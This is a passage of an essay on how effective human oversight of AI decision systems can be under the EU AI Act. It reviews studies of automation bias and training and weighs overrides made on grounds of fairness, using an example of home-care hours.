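Suppose the AI is wrong in 10% of 1,000 cases, and a reviewer overrides 60% of its wrong recommendations and 10% of its right ones. She corrects 60 mistakes and makes 90 new ones. To correct more mistakes than she makes, she has to be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one, or more than 49 times as likely if the AI is wrong in only 2% of cases. The forum post *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* adds that people come to trust accurate systems, and are then less likely to notice when those systems fail.

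This calculation counts all mistakes equally. A reviewer who stops one wrongful cut to a disabled man's care might be worth having even if she also approves a few unnecessary hours of care for other people.

Good evidence supports the third premise. Alex Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) found that judges in Kentucky were more likely to override a lenient recommendation for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white defendants. The Joint Research Centre's results also support the premise. But such studies only show how people perform in particular conditions, so they don't rule out better performance in better conditions.

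Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) try to specify those better conditions in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They argue that effective overseers need the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, control over their own actions, and intentions that fit the role. The professionals in the experiment could change the outcome, since their choice was final, but they had little information and no feedback, and their pay gave them a reason to care about profit. Their failure to prevent discrimination is therefore weaker evidence against overseers who have a proper case file and clear instructions to look for it. Green could reply that a busy benefits office is probably more like the experiment than the ideal.

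The condition about intentions also leaves open the same question as the Act, because people can disagree about which intentions fit the role. For example, a bank might want its overseers to protect its money, while an applicant would want them to protect her interests.

Johann Laux accepts much of Green's third premise in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023). He thinks we should treat overseers as democracies treat politicians, by expecting them to be fallible and designing institutions accordingly. His principles include making overseers justify their decisions, limiting their terms and having them decide collectively. The Act already requires something similar for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though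 governments can drop this rule for police and border work.

Green also favours institutional checks. He wants agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that using it is appropriate and that the proposed oversight works, and then to submit their case to public review. The remaining disagreement is largely about the burden of proof. The AI Act lets an employer appoint a trained person and assume she will be effective, whereas Green would want to see her catch some known errors first.

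### Does training reduce over-reliance?

Like many others, Gaudeul and colleagues recommend training overseers, but they didn't test it. The relevant experiments are mostly small and not very encouraging.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those offered sound advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the whole drop came from the three flawed cases, the doctors lost an average of about 28 points on each.

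Twenty hours is far more training than most overseers are likely to get, and it didn't make these doctors immune. Because all of them had taken the course, the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

Puppart and Aru (2025) did include an untrained group in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*. They gave 36 high school students maths puzzles with advice from ChatGPT that was wrong half the time. Some students first read a text about how ChatGPT works and its limits. Across both groups, students adopted 52.1% of the wrong suggestions. Reading the text didn't significantly reduce this, and it made students ignore correct suggestions more often. With so few students, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit, but the extra distrust should still concern employers. In the formula above,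 the text would have raised f without clearly raising h.

Letting reviewers experience failures during training may work better than warning them. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated industrial process with the help of an automated adviser. Those who had seen the adviser fail during training checked its later advice more thoroughly. This fits the finding that feedback on specific passages taught people to recognise AI text, while written advice barely helped.

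Employers could also choose overseers who are already sceptical of AI. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 people check an AI's suggestions on an annotation task. People's attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than their demographics did, and sceptics caught more errors. Paying for accuracy had no consistent effect. When people had to correct the errors they flagged, they accepted more wrong suggestions, presumably because accepting was less work. Employers can expect the same if they make overseers write a page to justify each override but nothing to justify agreeing.

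Another option is to change what the overseer sees. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this with 199 people in *To Trust or to Think*. In one version, people made a decision before they saw the AI's. In others, they had to wait for the AI's advice or ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but people liked them less. If an overseer records her verdict first, there is also evidence of what she thought before the AI could influence her.

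All of these experiments used tasks with correct answers, so they can show whether training helps an overseer notice a wrong diagnosis, but not whether it helps her recognise an unfair decision.

### An accurate recommendation that seems unfair

In the Joint Research Centre's banking models, leaving out gender and nationality cut accuracy from 91.7% to 84.5%. An overseer who looked only for technical faults would have had reason to prefer the discriminatory model. She could settle this case by law, which restricts discrimination by gender and nationality, but other cases are harder.

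Suppose a city uses an AI to recommend weekly hours of home help for elderly people. Its developer trained it to predict who will end up in hospital without more help. It recommends 14 hours for a man with dementia who lives alone, but only six for a man in the same condition whose daughter lives with him. The overseer has taken a course on technical faults, so she checks whether the records are correct, whether the system has data on enough similar people, and whether its past predictions for them came true. She finds no problems, and the daughter's care does keep her father out of hospital.

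The daughter has also given up her job to provide it. The overseer thinks it unfair to give a family less help because one of its members is already exhausting herself. The overseer accepts the prediction, so she isn't making a skill error. More training in spotting faults wouldn't change her mind, and might teach her that a case with no faults needs no further thought.

If she raises the man's hours to 14, she is using a power that Article 14 was written to secure. But if the budget is fixed, the extra eight hours have to come from other people, perhaps from someone who lives alone and will fall without them. A colleague may decide the next case differently, so two daughters in the same position could get different amounts of help depending on who reviewed their case. If the city judges overrides by hospital admissions, it will count hers as a mistake, because the man would probably have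 stayed out of hospital with six hours.

The city could ask overseers to record whether they overrode a prediction because it was wrong or because it was right but the result was unfair. Reports of wrong predictions should go to the developer, and reports of unfair results to whoever is responsible for care policy. If overseers cite unfairness in 30 of 40 overrides for families with a live-in carer, the council should decide openly how much unpaid care ought to count and apply its decision to every family.

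Gaudeul and colleagues also recommend that organisations document and review overrides, mainly to detect prejudice. That would be necessary here too, because an overseer who grants extra hours only to families like her own could also give "unfair" as her reason.
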